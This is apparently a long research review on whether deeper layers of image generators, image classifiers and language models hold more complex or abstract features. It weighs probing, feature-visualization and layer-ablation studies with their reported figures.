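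This could explain why a late layer controls hue in EigenGAN. Changing the hue of a finished image takes very little computation, so a code that enters just before the last block can control it. Changing someone's pose means redrawing the whole face, which takes more layers. Designs like these may therefore order features by how much computation they need, which can differ from ordering them by spatial scale.

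### Changing the noise in a diffusion model

Zhao and colleagues contrast stacked codes with diffusion models, in which engineers decide in advance how the image is destroyed. The usual process adds white noise, which has the same variance at every spatial frequency, so it hides the weak, fine detail of photographs first. In *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024), Sander Dieleman compares the resulting coarse-to-fine generation to language models, which produce text one token after another. An image diffusion model generates approximately one spatial frequency after another, from low to high.

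Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, tested whether models need this order. Let C_k be the variance of real images at frequency k. With white noise, the signal-to-noise ratio at that frequency is

a_t · C_k / (1 − a_t).

If the noise instead has variance C_k at each frequency, C_k cancels out and the ratio becomes a_t / (1 − a_t) everywhere. For a coarse pattern with a variance of 100 and a fine one with a variance of 0.01, the ratios are as follows:

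| a_t | White noise, coarse | White noise, fine | Matched noise, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With white noise, the fine pattern is already weaker than the noise when a_t is 0.99, while the coarse pattern stays stronger than the noise until a_t falls to about 0.01. With matched noise, both patterns become weaker than the noise when a_t falls below 0.5.

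Falck and colleagues trained U-Nets with both kinds of noise on three sets of photographs. The trained models reproduced whichever order the noise had imposed. With white noise, coarse patterns appeared first, and with matched noise, all frequencies developed at the same rate. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the schedules so that both kinds of noise had the same average signal-to-noise ratio at each step, and they did this for two different schedules. With 1,000 generation steps, the Fréchet inception distances (lower is better) were:

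| Photographs | Schedule 1, white | Schedule 1, matched | Schedule 2, white | Schedule 2, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | 17.70 | 15.73 | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| Celebrity faces, 64 pixels | 8.62 | 8.56 | 6.59 | 10.37 |
| Churches, 128 pixels | 23.22 | 19.80 | 20.09 | 24.05 |

Falck and colleagues conclude that matched noise performs about as well as white noise. That seems right for CIFAR-10 and churches, where the best result for matched noise is slightly ahead, but white noise is clearly better on faces. However, matched noise reproduced fine detail more accurately. A simple classifier that used only the highest 5% of frequencies could tell CIFAR-10 images generated with white noise from real ones 62% of the time. With matched noise, the figure was 52%, barely better than guessing.

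Mao and Li (2026) reached a similar result in a smaller study, *Flicker-DDPM*, using noise in which nearby pixels are correlated, so that its spectrum roughly follows that of CIFAR-10. All frequencies again developed together, whereas with white noise the higher frequencies hardly changed until after step 350 of 500. The correlated noise gave a Fréchet inception distance of 12.24 in 150 steps, compared with 13.02 for white noise in 500. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that models with white noise generate fine detail only to fill in blocks of colour they have already generated, and that noise with an image-like spectrum should avoid this.

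Engineers can also restore the order deliberately. *Everything at Every Scale* (2026) uses matched noise but also blurs the image, multiplying the component at each frequency k by e^(−k²λ/2), where λ grows with the noise level. Signal and noise are equally strong when λ = ln 2 / k², so a pattern with twice the frequency is lost at a quarter of the λ. This formula doesn't depend on the variance of the images, so the order comes entirely from the blur.

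These experiments show that a diffusion model can generate good small images without working from coarse to fine. But the usual order depends only partly on the engineers' choices, because white noise would produce no order in data with equal variance at every frequency.

The opposite order may be much harder to learn. Falck and colleagues also designed a process that hides coarse patterns first, and it failed in numerous experiments, although they say they can't prove that no model could learn it. The difficulty may be partly numerical. Reversing the two signal-to-noise ratios in the example above requires noise with a standard deviation of 100 for the coarse pattern and 0.01 for the fine one, and a single network has to handle both.

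A recent result seems to suggest that the order matters after all. In *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026) divided ImageNet photographs into 16-by-16-pixel patches. Just 8 of the patches' 768 principal components account for 90% of their variance. When Liang and colleagues rescaled all 768 components to equal variance and trained the same kind of model on the result, the Fréchet inception distance rose from 10.19 to 132.95.

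The rescaling also changed the network's inputs and what it had to predict, so this test does not isolate the effect of the order. It evened out the variance only within patches, so structures spanning many patches could still outlast the noise. Falck and colleagues also weighted errors equally at every frequency, but their U-Nets still received and produced ordinary pixels, and their images stayed good. The failure therefore probably has more to do with how the network represents patches than with the order in which noise hides them.

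Falck and colleagues, like Mao and Li, measured frequencies and image quality, not when the class becomes fixed. In the simplified theory of the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), noise corrupts every bottom symbol equally, so the class transition doesn't depend on fine detail disappearing first. A forward-backward experiment with matched noise could show whether the same is true of photographs. If the class still changed abruptly while small parts survived, the noise spectrum could not be the reason for the change.

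### What the design leaves open

A network's design can allow a hierarchy of features without determining what those features are. *Depth and Representation in Vision Models* (2022) describes a ResNet-50 trained on 10,000 images of random noise with random labels. The network learned to recognise these images, but its middle layers represented images less clearly than those of either an untrained ResNet-50 or one trained on ImageNet. It turned natural images into patterns almost indistinguishable from its training noise. All three networks had the same receptive fields, so receptive fields can't account for the difference.

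*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared untrained versions of 79 architectures with trained networks. The untrained networks shared some structure, but it differed strongly from the structure trained networks share. They were also worse at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, with an average correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.36 for trained networks. The 0.16 correlation is still a sizeable contribution from design.

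EigenGAN's results also vary between training runs of the same design. He and colleagues report that gender and pose get separate directions in some runs and share one in an earlier block in others. In some runs, no direction for eyeglasses appears, which they attribute mainly to how few of the photographs include eyeglasses.

Networks can also learn hierarchical data efficiently without growing receptive fields. Every unit in the first layer of a fully connected network can depend on the whole input, yet such networks learned the RHM about as efficiently as convolutional ones.

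## Whether deeper layers of image classifiers hold more complex features

Visualizations popularized the idea that deeper layers hold more complex features. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus traced the strongest responses in a convolutional network back to the pixels that caused them. Early layers responded to edges, corners and colours, middle layers to textures, and the last layers to dog faces, birds' legs and whole objects. In 2017, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert generated images that strongly activated the units of GoogLeNet, a deeper classifier, and arranged the images in a similar order, from edges through textures and parts to objects.

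Alsallakh and colleagues describe four methods of feature visualization, which shows what parts of a network respond to. The first covers parts of a photograph to see which part the response depends on. The second, used by Zeiler and Fergus, runs the response backwards through the layers to the pixels. The third synthesises an image that gives a layer the same activations as a given photograph. The fourth, used by Olah's group, needs no photograph and adjusts an image until it activates a unit as strongly as possible.

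The pictures show only what excites a unit most, and a unit that peaks on dog faces may also respond moderately to many other things. Early synthetic images were often hard to recognise. Later ones became clearer partly because researchers pushed them towards the look of natural photographs, so some of the visible structure comes from the method. A person also has to judge that an eye is more complex than a stripe. Pictures of single units don't show how well a whole layer can tell classes apart, which Alsallakh and colleagues set out to examine.

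### Class groups in AlexNet and GoogLeNet

The study examined AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and GoogLeNet. Both classify photographs into 1,000 classes and were trained on about 1.2 million images, with another 50,000 used for validation.

One study began by examining image classifiers' mistakes in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell records how often the network assigned images from the row's class to the column's class. With the classes ordered by similarity, more than 98% of the mistakes fell into two blocks, one for natural objects and one for artifacts. Each block contained smaller blocks of similar classes. Ordering the classes by the WordNet hierarchy gave the same grouping, although the networks had never received that hierarchy in training.

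To see which layers could separate these groups, they first looked at single neurons. They scored each neuron's relevance to a group as

R = (lower quartile of its responses to images in the group) / (upper quartile of its responses to all other images).

If R is above 1, at least three quarters of the group's images excite the neuron more than three quarters of the other images do. No neuron in an early stage of GoogLeNet responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, but some in a later stage did. Some neurons that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because they detected a pose that the two groups share.

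They then trained a linear probe on each layer and counted a guess as correct if it fell anywhere in the right group. Probes on early layers separated the broadest groups almost as well as the output layer did, while narrower groups needed deeper layers. They published no accuracies for individual layers, so it is hard to say how close the early layers came.

Even this order had exceptions. GoogLeNet was worse than the shallower AlexNet at recognising ping-pong balls and horizontal bars, which are narrow classes but have simple images. A probe on GoogLeNet's intermediate layers recognised both classes better than its output did.

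Alsallakh and colleagues also trained AlexNet to separate broad groups of classes before narrower ones. They attached side branches that had to sort images into three groups at the first layer and into more groups at later layers, then removed the branches after training. The share of images whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. This shows that early layers can help separate broad groups when trained to, but not that they do so without that training. The branches also gave the early layers a more direct training signal, so a comparison with branches that use arbitrary groups would be needed to tell how much the hierarchy itself contributed.

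### Why separating broad groups is not evidence of parts

Images in a broad category can share a very simple feature, such as colour. When Alsallakh and colleagues converted the test photographs to greyscale, GoogLeNet's precision fell by 60 percentage points for fruits and 67 for dishes. Colour is available from the first layer, so a probe there could get some information about whether an image shows fruit before the network has combined simple features into object parts.

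Recognising a narrow class can depend on a combination of simple properties. In one of GoogLeNet's intermediate layers, the four neurons most relevant to strawberries detected red things, dotted things, things with bumps and natural objects with a triangular shape. "Strawberry" is a narrower category than "fruit", and recognising it takes more properties. But redness is not a part of a strawberry in the way that an eye is part of a head, so complexity increases here without a hierarchy of parts.

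The scoring also favours broad groups, because a wrong guess can still land in the right group. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, work out by how much. Suppose a classifier names the right class with probability A, and its mistakes are spread at random over groups that contain shares P₁, P₂ and so on of the images. Its accuracy on the groups is then

A + (1 − A) · (P₁² + P₂² + …).

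Malashin and colleagues divide ImageNet into 522 classes of artifacts, 398 of animals and 80 others, so two classes chosen at random have about a 44% chance of falling in the same group. A probe with only 20% accuracy on the individual classes would therefore get about 55% on three groups of these sizes, even if the classes were grouped at random. A fair test has to compare accuracy on the real groups with accuracy on random groups of the same sizes.

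### Broad groups in training and in the layers

Malashin and colleagues compared how quickly classifiers learn real and random groups of classes. They trained several classifiers on the 1,000 classes, then scored them on broad groups, such as "animal" for "dog", without training them on the groups. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the three real groups in 6 epochs, but needed 64 epochs for random groups of the same sizes.

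The advantage shrinks as the groups get narrower. For images of animals, ResNet-50 needed the following numbers of epochs:

| Number of groups | WordNet groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 |
| 7 | 20 | 109 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 |

This is strong evidence that classifiers learn broad distinctions first, as the theory of linear networks predicts. The effect also appeared in a vision transformer and a small convolutional network, and less clearly on the small photographs of CIFAR-100.

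Early layers settle sooner in training than late ones, so Malashin and colleagues considered whether the network learns the broad groups first because early layers are enough to recognise them. They trained probes on a fully trained ResNet-18 and scored them on the three broad groups. Random guessing would score 43.7%. The last column of the table compares each probe's improvement over that score with the improvement at the output.

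| Probe location | Accuracy on three broad groups | Share of the output's improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 73.2% | 57% |
| Block 2 | 79.6% | 69% |
| Block 3 | 87.7% | 84% |
| Block 4 | 95.5% | 99% |
| Output | 95.8% | 100% |

The first block accounts for more than half of the improvement, but its error rate is still more than six times that of the output. In ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, no intermediate layer matched the top layer on broad groups.

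This contradicts the report that AlexNet's early layers come close to its output, though the networks and probes differ. Malashin and colleagues trained their probes on only ten images per class, which probably understates what early layers contain. In ResNet-18, probes trained on the full dataset did significantly better, but accuracy still rose with depth. Malashin and colleagues also give figures for each layer, so theirs is the better evidence. Probes identify both broad and narrow groups more accurately in deeper layers, with broad groups starting at a higher accuracy, so the two are not split between early and late layers.

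A similar result appeared without probes, when the distances between classes in a layer's activations were compared with the distances between the same classes in WordNet. In ResNet-50, the correlation rose from 0.31 after the first block to 0.60 at the output. If early layers specialised in the broadest categories, we might expect a higher correlation after the first block.

Malashin and colleagues also tested whether broad groups come first in training because a blurred image is enough to recognise them. They blurred the test images by different amounts and compared networks from early and late in training. The early networks depended on fine detail at least as much as the late ones, both for broad groups and for single classes. Category level and spatial scale therefore seem to be separate here, although "coarse to fine" could plausibly describe either.

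### Following confusions through the layers

Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, also use confusion matrices, but make one for every probed layer. Their method, GRAPHIC, trains a linear probe on a layer, records which classes the probe confuses, and represents these confusions as arrows in a network whose nodes are the classes. They can train the probe on the true labels, to measure how separable the classes are at that layer, or on the classifier's own predictions, to show how close the layer is to the classifier's final output.

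After one epoch of training on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 was right only 3% of the time and called many unrelated images a keyboard, the sea or a possum. By epoch 26, at 55% accuracy, its confusions had formed separate clusters for people, trees and animals. By epoch 71, at 70% accuracy, there were more clusters and fewer confusions between them.

A score called assortativity measures how well the confusions match a given grouping, and it is 1 if every confusion stays inside its group. For the division into natural and man-made things, the score was already fairly high after one epoch and kept rising. For CIFAR-100's 20 official groups, such as small mammals and large carnivores, it stayed fairly low but was higher in deeper layers.

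However, the two scores are hard to compare. Under the formula Fröhlich and colleagues print, if confusions were unrelated to the M groups, the score would be about 1/(M + 1), which is 0.33 for two groups and 0.05 for twenty. They acknowledge that group size explains part of the difference. The official groups are also odd because they split mammals into several categories, with little reason for a classifier to keep them apart.

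Some early confusions come from an object's surroundings rather than its kind or parts. In ResNet-50's second block, the probe often mistook flatfish for men, because many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding up the catch. The confusion was much weaker in the last block because the later blocks helped separate the labelled object from its surroundings.

Probes on the third and fourth blocks of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate, so the last block did little to make the classes more separable. In a vision transformer, the early blocks separated classes better at first, then worse as training continued. Fröhlich and colleagues found this in transformers with 4, 8 and 12 blocks, and on a second dataset. Malashin and colleagues saw it in their transformer too, and suggest that training removes excess information from the part of the activations they probed. The information at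 a given depth can therefore change during training, even after the network has learned to recognise the classes.

### How late a feature becomes readable

All these experiments ask about labels that people chose. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, start from the network's own features. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and used an algorithm to find 10,000 directions in its second-to-last layer, about five for every neuron, that together reconstruct the layer's activations. For each feature z, they defined complexity as

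K(z) = 1 − (1/n) · (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_n),

where n is the number of layers and I_ℓ is the amount by which a linear probe on layer ℓ reduces the uncertainty about z. Suppose that there are ten layers and that 0.9 counts as reading a feature well. A feature that scores 0.9 at every layer has a complexity of 0.1. One that scores 0 until the last two layers, then 0.9 in both, has a complexity of 0.82.

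The simplest features included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features related to people and trademarks were of intermediate complexity, and the most complex included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. This broadly supports the compositional reading, since ears and legs are parts with a definite structure. It does not support the idea that features progress from small to large, because sky can fill half a photograph and a whisker may be only a few pixels wide.

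The measure can't test whether deeper layers hold more complex features, because it defines a complex feature as one that can be read out only from deeper layers. It also covers only features still present in the second-to-last layer. The definition doesn't guarantee the interesting results, such as which kinds of feature score as most and least complex, or the tendency of complex features to appear later in training (a correlation of nearly 0.5).

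Fel and colleagues also looked at how features travel. ResNet-50 has residual connections, which add each block's result to its input:

f_(ℓ+1) = f_ℓ + g_ℓ(f_ℓ).

The addition carries f_ℓ forward, so the block g_ℓ doesn't have to reproduce anything already in it. From the third block onwards, the carried-forward part held nearly all the relevant information for the 100 simplest features. For the 100 most complex, the carried-forward part and the block's output both built up the feature gradually. A deep layer of such a network therefore contains complex features in addition to the simple ones.

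Fel and colleagues also measured each feature's importance, meaning how much it contributes to the classifier's decision. After one epoch, importance and complexity were unrelated, but by the end of training the network relied mainly on simple features. The average complexity of all features rose quickly and then levelled off, while that of the most important 1% fell during training. They compare this process to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers.

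If that is right, a feature has no fixed depth, and its layer reflects how useful it is to the network as well as how many parts it has. But the study extracted a new set of features at every epoch, so the top 1% late in training may be different features from those before. Simple features could have replaced complex ones in that group without any feature changing layers. The measure also assumes that each layer presents its information in the form that best suits a linear probe, which the paper concedes is clearly false early in training. Following a fixed set of labelled features through the epochs would be more convincing.

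### Measures that rise with depth and measures that peak

Other researchers measure the complexity of a whole layer. Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, start from the non-linear step, which turns a neuron off when its sum is negative. A neuron that is always on or always off behaves linearly, so they count only switching. If a neuron is on with probability p, its complexity in bits is

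H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a neuron's on/off state is 1 bit if the neuron is on half the time, 0.47 bits if it is on 90% of the time and 0 if it never switches. A layer's complexity is the entropy of its neurons' joint on/off pattern. Two neurons that are each on half the time have a joint entropy of 2 bits if they switch independently, but only 1 bit if they always switch together.

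In ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, the complexity per neuron tended to rise with depth but fell in the last layers. Janik and Witaszczyk think it falls because the network has to reduce everything to ten classes. The fall was much smaller with 100 classes. On coloured handwritten digits, an easier task, complexity was nearly flat across layers. The top layers were more complex on harder datasets mainly because their neurons switched more independently.

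They found that effective dimension also rose with depth. This measure depends on how evenly the variance of a layer's activations is spread over its principal components. If r_i is component i's share of the variance, the effective dimension is exp(−Σ r_i · ln r_i). Two components with equal shares give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38.

Neither measure requires a hierarchy of parts. When Janik and Witaszczyk gave the training images random labels, the networks that memorised the labels had fairly high switching complexity throughout. Those networks were doing something complicated, but recognising a leopard's eyes or head could not have helped them predict a random label.

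A third measure, the number of distinct features in a layer, gives a different profile. *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (Chen, Zhou and Yan, 2023) counts them by repeatedly merging the two features in a layer with the most similar incoming and outgoing weights, until the remaining features are sufficiently different. In VGG16, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, merging removed 77% of the parameters while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%, so many features were near duplicates.

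The number of distinct features in VGG networks rose over the first layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Part of the rise comes from the architecture, because VGG16's layers widen from 64 features to 512 and a layer can't have more distinct features than it has features. The fall is more informative because the last layers all have the same width. Chen and colleagues leave its cause open. The network may discard features or combine many simple ones into a few complex ones.

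These results can all be true because they concern different properties of a layer. A layer with 300 different edge detectors has many distinct features, all simple by Fel and colleagues' measure, while a layer with ten detectors for whole animals has few, though each might become readable only at the end of the network. Switching complexity would depend on how independently the detectors turned on and off, regardless of what they detected. So neither the peak in VGG nor the rise in ResNet-56 settles whether later features are more complex.

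### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, where receptive fields grow with depth, so the architecture itself favours small features in early layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and can combine information from all of them from the first layer onwards. Apart from this division into patches, its design doesn't force early features to be small.

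Engineers still rely on the traditional view that deeper layers hold more complex features. *LSA-PAST* (2026) adapts a vision transformer to new combinations of attributes and objects. It assigns colours, textures and edges to roughly the first four layers, objects to the next four, and relations across the whole image to the rest, and it places its added components according to this division.

The most thorough check so far is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). It covers a transformer trained on class labels, one trained to match images with captions (CLIP) and one trained without labels (DINOv2). For each layer, the researchers hand-labelled 200 features, about 6,600 in all. They found these features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

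The feature labels range from colours and lines in early layers to objects in later ones. One first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only those that fit inside a single patch. A feature several layers later responds to the foreheads of many different animals. In a blind test, people found features in the middle layers harder to interpret than those in the early or late layers. Some middle-layer features represented vanishing points or the gap between two objects, which have no obvious place in a hierarchy of parts or kinds.

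Automatic labelling gives a similar order. According to *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), words for colours and textures match CLIP's activations best in layers 2 to 5, and words for objects and activities in layers 9 to 12. This held across eight datasets, although the method can't identify features that its fixed list of words doesn't cover. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) reports that even sparse autoencoders trained on noise find repeating patterns and textures in early layers, and dogs, mountains and crowds in later ones. Those examples suggest that the order doesn't depend on training the autoencoders on photographs, but they are hand-picked.

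*CoME-VL* (2026) maps which regions influence each layer of two recent models, DINOv3 and SigLIP2. It describes attention shifting in the deeper layers from whole objects to the most distinctive regions, which is the opposite of the usual progression from parts to wholes. This is weak evidence, because the maps show where a model gets its information, not what it represents there.

The residual replacement study also tested whether later features depend on earlier ones. For 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the researchers selected circuits, which are small sets of features linked from layer to layer. Averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits reproduced 94% of the label-trained transformer's preference for a class, 85% of DINOv2's and 82% of CLIP's. Removing a circuit's features in one layer weakened its later features by about 54%, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits.

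Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that networks build complex features from simple ones. But a transformer adds each layer's result to its input, so a "dog" feature in layer 9 may simply persist into layer 10. Removing it would then weaken the later feature, even though the later feature wasn't built from simpler ones. An experiment would have to distinguish links between different features from links between copies of the same one.

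### How to separate parts from kinds

Hand labels in transformers and probes in ResNet-50 provide good evidence that features people describe as structured parts or objects tend to become readable in deeper layers than colours and lines. The evidence is weaker that broad categories separate in earlier layers and narrow ones in deeper layers, because depth improves the separation of both. The clear order from broad to narrow appears over the course of training. None of these studies shows that a trained classifier recognises wholes by way of their parts.

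Computer-generated animals would be a better test than photographs, where parts, kinds and sizes vary together. In one set of images, colour could mark the broad group and a particular combination of head, legs and tail could mark the species. A second set could swap these roles. If depth follows category level, probes should detect the broad group in earlier layers than the species in both sets. If depth follows composition, they should detect the species first in the second set. The sets would need equal numbers of groups at both levels and parts drawn at many sizes. The test would also need an untrained copy of each network as a control, because probes can detect shape and texture in untrained networks too.

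An experimenter could then erase the "head" feature from a middle layer and see whether the later "animal" feature fails. It should fail more often than after erasing an equally strong feature irrelevant to the animal. It should also fail for images in which the head is needed to identify the animal, but not when colour is enough. Cagnetta and colleagues could trace parts through the layers this way because they had written the rules of their artificial strings. GoogLeNet relies on colour to recognise fruit, which suggests that the order in the second set would reverse, at least in the early layers.

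## Whether language models build abstraction layer by layer

Language models, like vision transformers, can be used to test whether features become more abstract with depth when receptive fields do not grow. Most are also transformers, in which a step called attention lets each token draw on the activations of distant tokens from the first layer onwards.

### The order of language tasks in BERT

The best-known result concerns BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of a gap. Older language programs usually labelled parts of speech first, then worked out the grammar, then the meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence.

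They trained probes for eight tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT. Each probe received only the activations for the words it had to label, so anything it knew about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. The first probe for a task used only layer 0, which represents words without their context. The next used layers 0 and 1, and so on. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, the task's expected layer is

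E = (1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + 24·Δ₂₄) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₄).

A task that gains 6 points at layer 1, 3 points at layer 2 and 1 point at layer 12 has an expected layer of 2.4, even though its hardest examples need layer 12.

Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). The order was similar when a probe could use all the layers and learned how much weight to give each. But the tasks appeared much deeper by this second measure. The weights were mostly in layers 9 to 20, whereas for many tasks the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7. Tenney and colleagues think this is because shallow statistics are enough to guess the answers to many of the examples.

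The order also holds only on average. One of Tenney and colleagues' examples is a sports report in which a player "smoked toronto". According to their poster, by layer 3 the probes had identified Toronto as the one being beaten, but they didn't change its type from a place to an organisation until layer 7. Here the meaning of the sentence helped to settle the supposedly simpler question of what kind of entity Toronto was.

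*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) reports that the expected layers of different tasks can be very close together in the 12-layer BERT. The paper examines context length, the distance between the first and last words that a probe has to consider. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 4 at short context lengths and 6 at long ones, while names of people and places have 5 and 7. Dependencies come first at either length. But if the test set has only long dependencies and short names, names appear to come first, with an expected layer of 5 compared with 6 for dependencies. The real data allowed this kind of reversal for the same two tasks.

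For one pair of tasks, using the same mix of lengths for both changed the gap by 1.24 layers and made it more than 50 times larger. The original gap must therefore have been only about 0.02 layers. For another pair, the same adjustment removed 86% of a gap of about 0.85 layers. Slobodkin and colleagues could get 196 different rankings of seven tasks by varying the lengths. That is a small fraction of the 5,040 possible rankings, so the order isn't arbitrary, but the probes don't establish a single sequence.

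Context length in text corresponds to spatial scale in images. For four of the seven tasks, the expected layer rose as the test set included longer distances. Size and complexity are therefore hard to separate in language too, even though attention can connect tokens at any distance.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that the proposed separation of layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". They found stronger regularities when they also considered token positions, training rounds and random seeds. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports that two related grammatical contrasts were strongest at different layers in each of the 13 models it covers, so a single peak layer is a poor summary of where a model handles grammar.

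### Why abstraction may rise and then fall

A next-word predictor has to end with words. Its last step gives each token in the vocabulary the score

score = u · h,

where h is the last layer's activations, after rescaling, and u is a fixed vector for that token. Whatever the model has worked out can affect the output only by raising or lowering these scores. An English sentence and its French translation may mean the same thing, but they need different next words. The middle layers can represent the two sentences alike, while the last layers have to separate them again.

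This fits a result described in the 2025 review *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. In multilingual models, representations of different languages grew more similar until about three quarters of the way through the network, then became less similar.

Yang and colleagues tested the last step directly by removing the final block of Gemma 4 E2B, a model with 35 blocks. They used 18 concepts, each a translation from one language to another, with 80 word pairs per concept. Removing the block raised the average abstraction score, their measure of how consistent a concept's direction is, from 0.207 to 0.242, and the score rose for every concept. The final block therefore makes these concepts' directions slightly less consistent.

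Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Layer by Layer*, using each layer's activations for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The best layer was often near the middle, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%.

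Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training task, because it depended on the task in image models too. In four vision transformers that don't predict patches in sequence, accuracy rose steadily up to the last layer. In AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image from the earlier ones, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. However, one of the four, BEiT, has to reconstruct missing patches, so returning to low-level output can't be the whole explanation. Predicting in sequence may matter separately.

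*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) also found that predictions and general meaning peak at different depths. In six OPT and Pythia models, next-word prediction improved up to the last layer, but activations from a layer 40% to 70% of the way through best predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories.

Some layers of a language model predict brain scans better than others, and Cheng and colleagues argue that abstraction explains this better than next-word prediction does. They measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its activations vary across texts. In the largest Pythia model, intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of 0.94 with how well the layer predicted brain scans, while next-word error had a correlation of only −0.27. In the largest OPT model, the correlations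 were 0.85 and −0.83, so the two explanations did about equally well.

Their measure, intrinsic dimension, peaks in the middle layers, whereas Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy, a measure of spread, dips in the middle of Pythia. Both teams treat their result as a sign of abstraction. The results are compatible because prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text, while intrinsic dimension compares different texts. Tokens in the same text could become more alike while the texts remained distinct. Neither number measures abstraction directly, and nor does the count of distinct features, which peaks midway through VGG.

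The change from an abstract role to an answer is easiest to see in a small model from *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). The model sees an example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and has to complete a new one using two fixed tokens, x and y. Under ABA, the answer is whichever token plays the role of A. Under ABB, it is the other one. A probe trained only on ABA cases could therefore be detecting either the role or the answer, and testing it on ABB cases shows which:

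| Layer | Probe's accuracy if it detects the role | Probe's accuracy if it detects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7 onwards | 0% | 100% |

The role is only slightly abstract, since it just means which token came first. But the example shows that a deeper layer can be closer to the output without being more abstract.

*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) reports a similar change in models that handle both text and images. One of its questions is which continent the largest land animal lives on, which a model can answer without writing "elephant". The researchers turned activations into pictures to check for the unnamed concept. Just before the answer, the concept was recognisable for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 of the model Show-o2, but for none at layer 27. When a plain sentence named the concept, it was recognisable at both layers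 in all 15 cases, so the method still worked at layer 27.

Studies of individual features agree only in part. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that the layers of Gemma-3-4B up to about 15 to 17 mainly encode context. The number of features responding to the studied nouns then rises from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24, which the researchers interpret as the model starting to choose its next word. But *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a move from topic-specific concepts in early layers to more abstract ones in both middle and late layers. Some of those late concepts concern evaluating possible answers, so they can be both abstract and close to the output.

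### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model builds each step of a solution on the one before, problems with more steps should need more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign of this in large pretrained models.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less and had almost no effect on the processing of future tokens, apart from a few layers at the top. The second-half layers still mattered for predicting the next word, so they seem to adjust that prediction largely independently of one another.

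They then calculated the average depth of the layers that mattered, weighting each layer by its effect. This average stayed about the same for harder mathematics problems and for questions that required linking more facts. In another test, they predicted the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread similar computations over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found that models used about the same depth for everyday language questions, primary-school mathematics and competition problems.

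Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. They gave models family stories with 2 to 10 links. In a two-link story, for example, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. To follow the answer through the layers, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step directly to an earlier layer's output, skipping the layers in between.

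In all the models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, family words became readable about two thirds of the way through the layers. In several of the largest, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. But their own evidence for pretrained models is modest, and the effect was clearer after they retrained all of a model's weights on the task.

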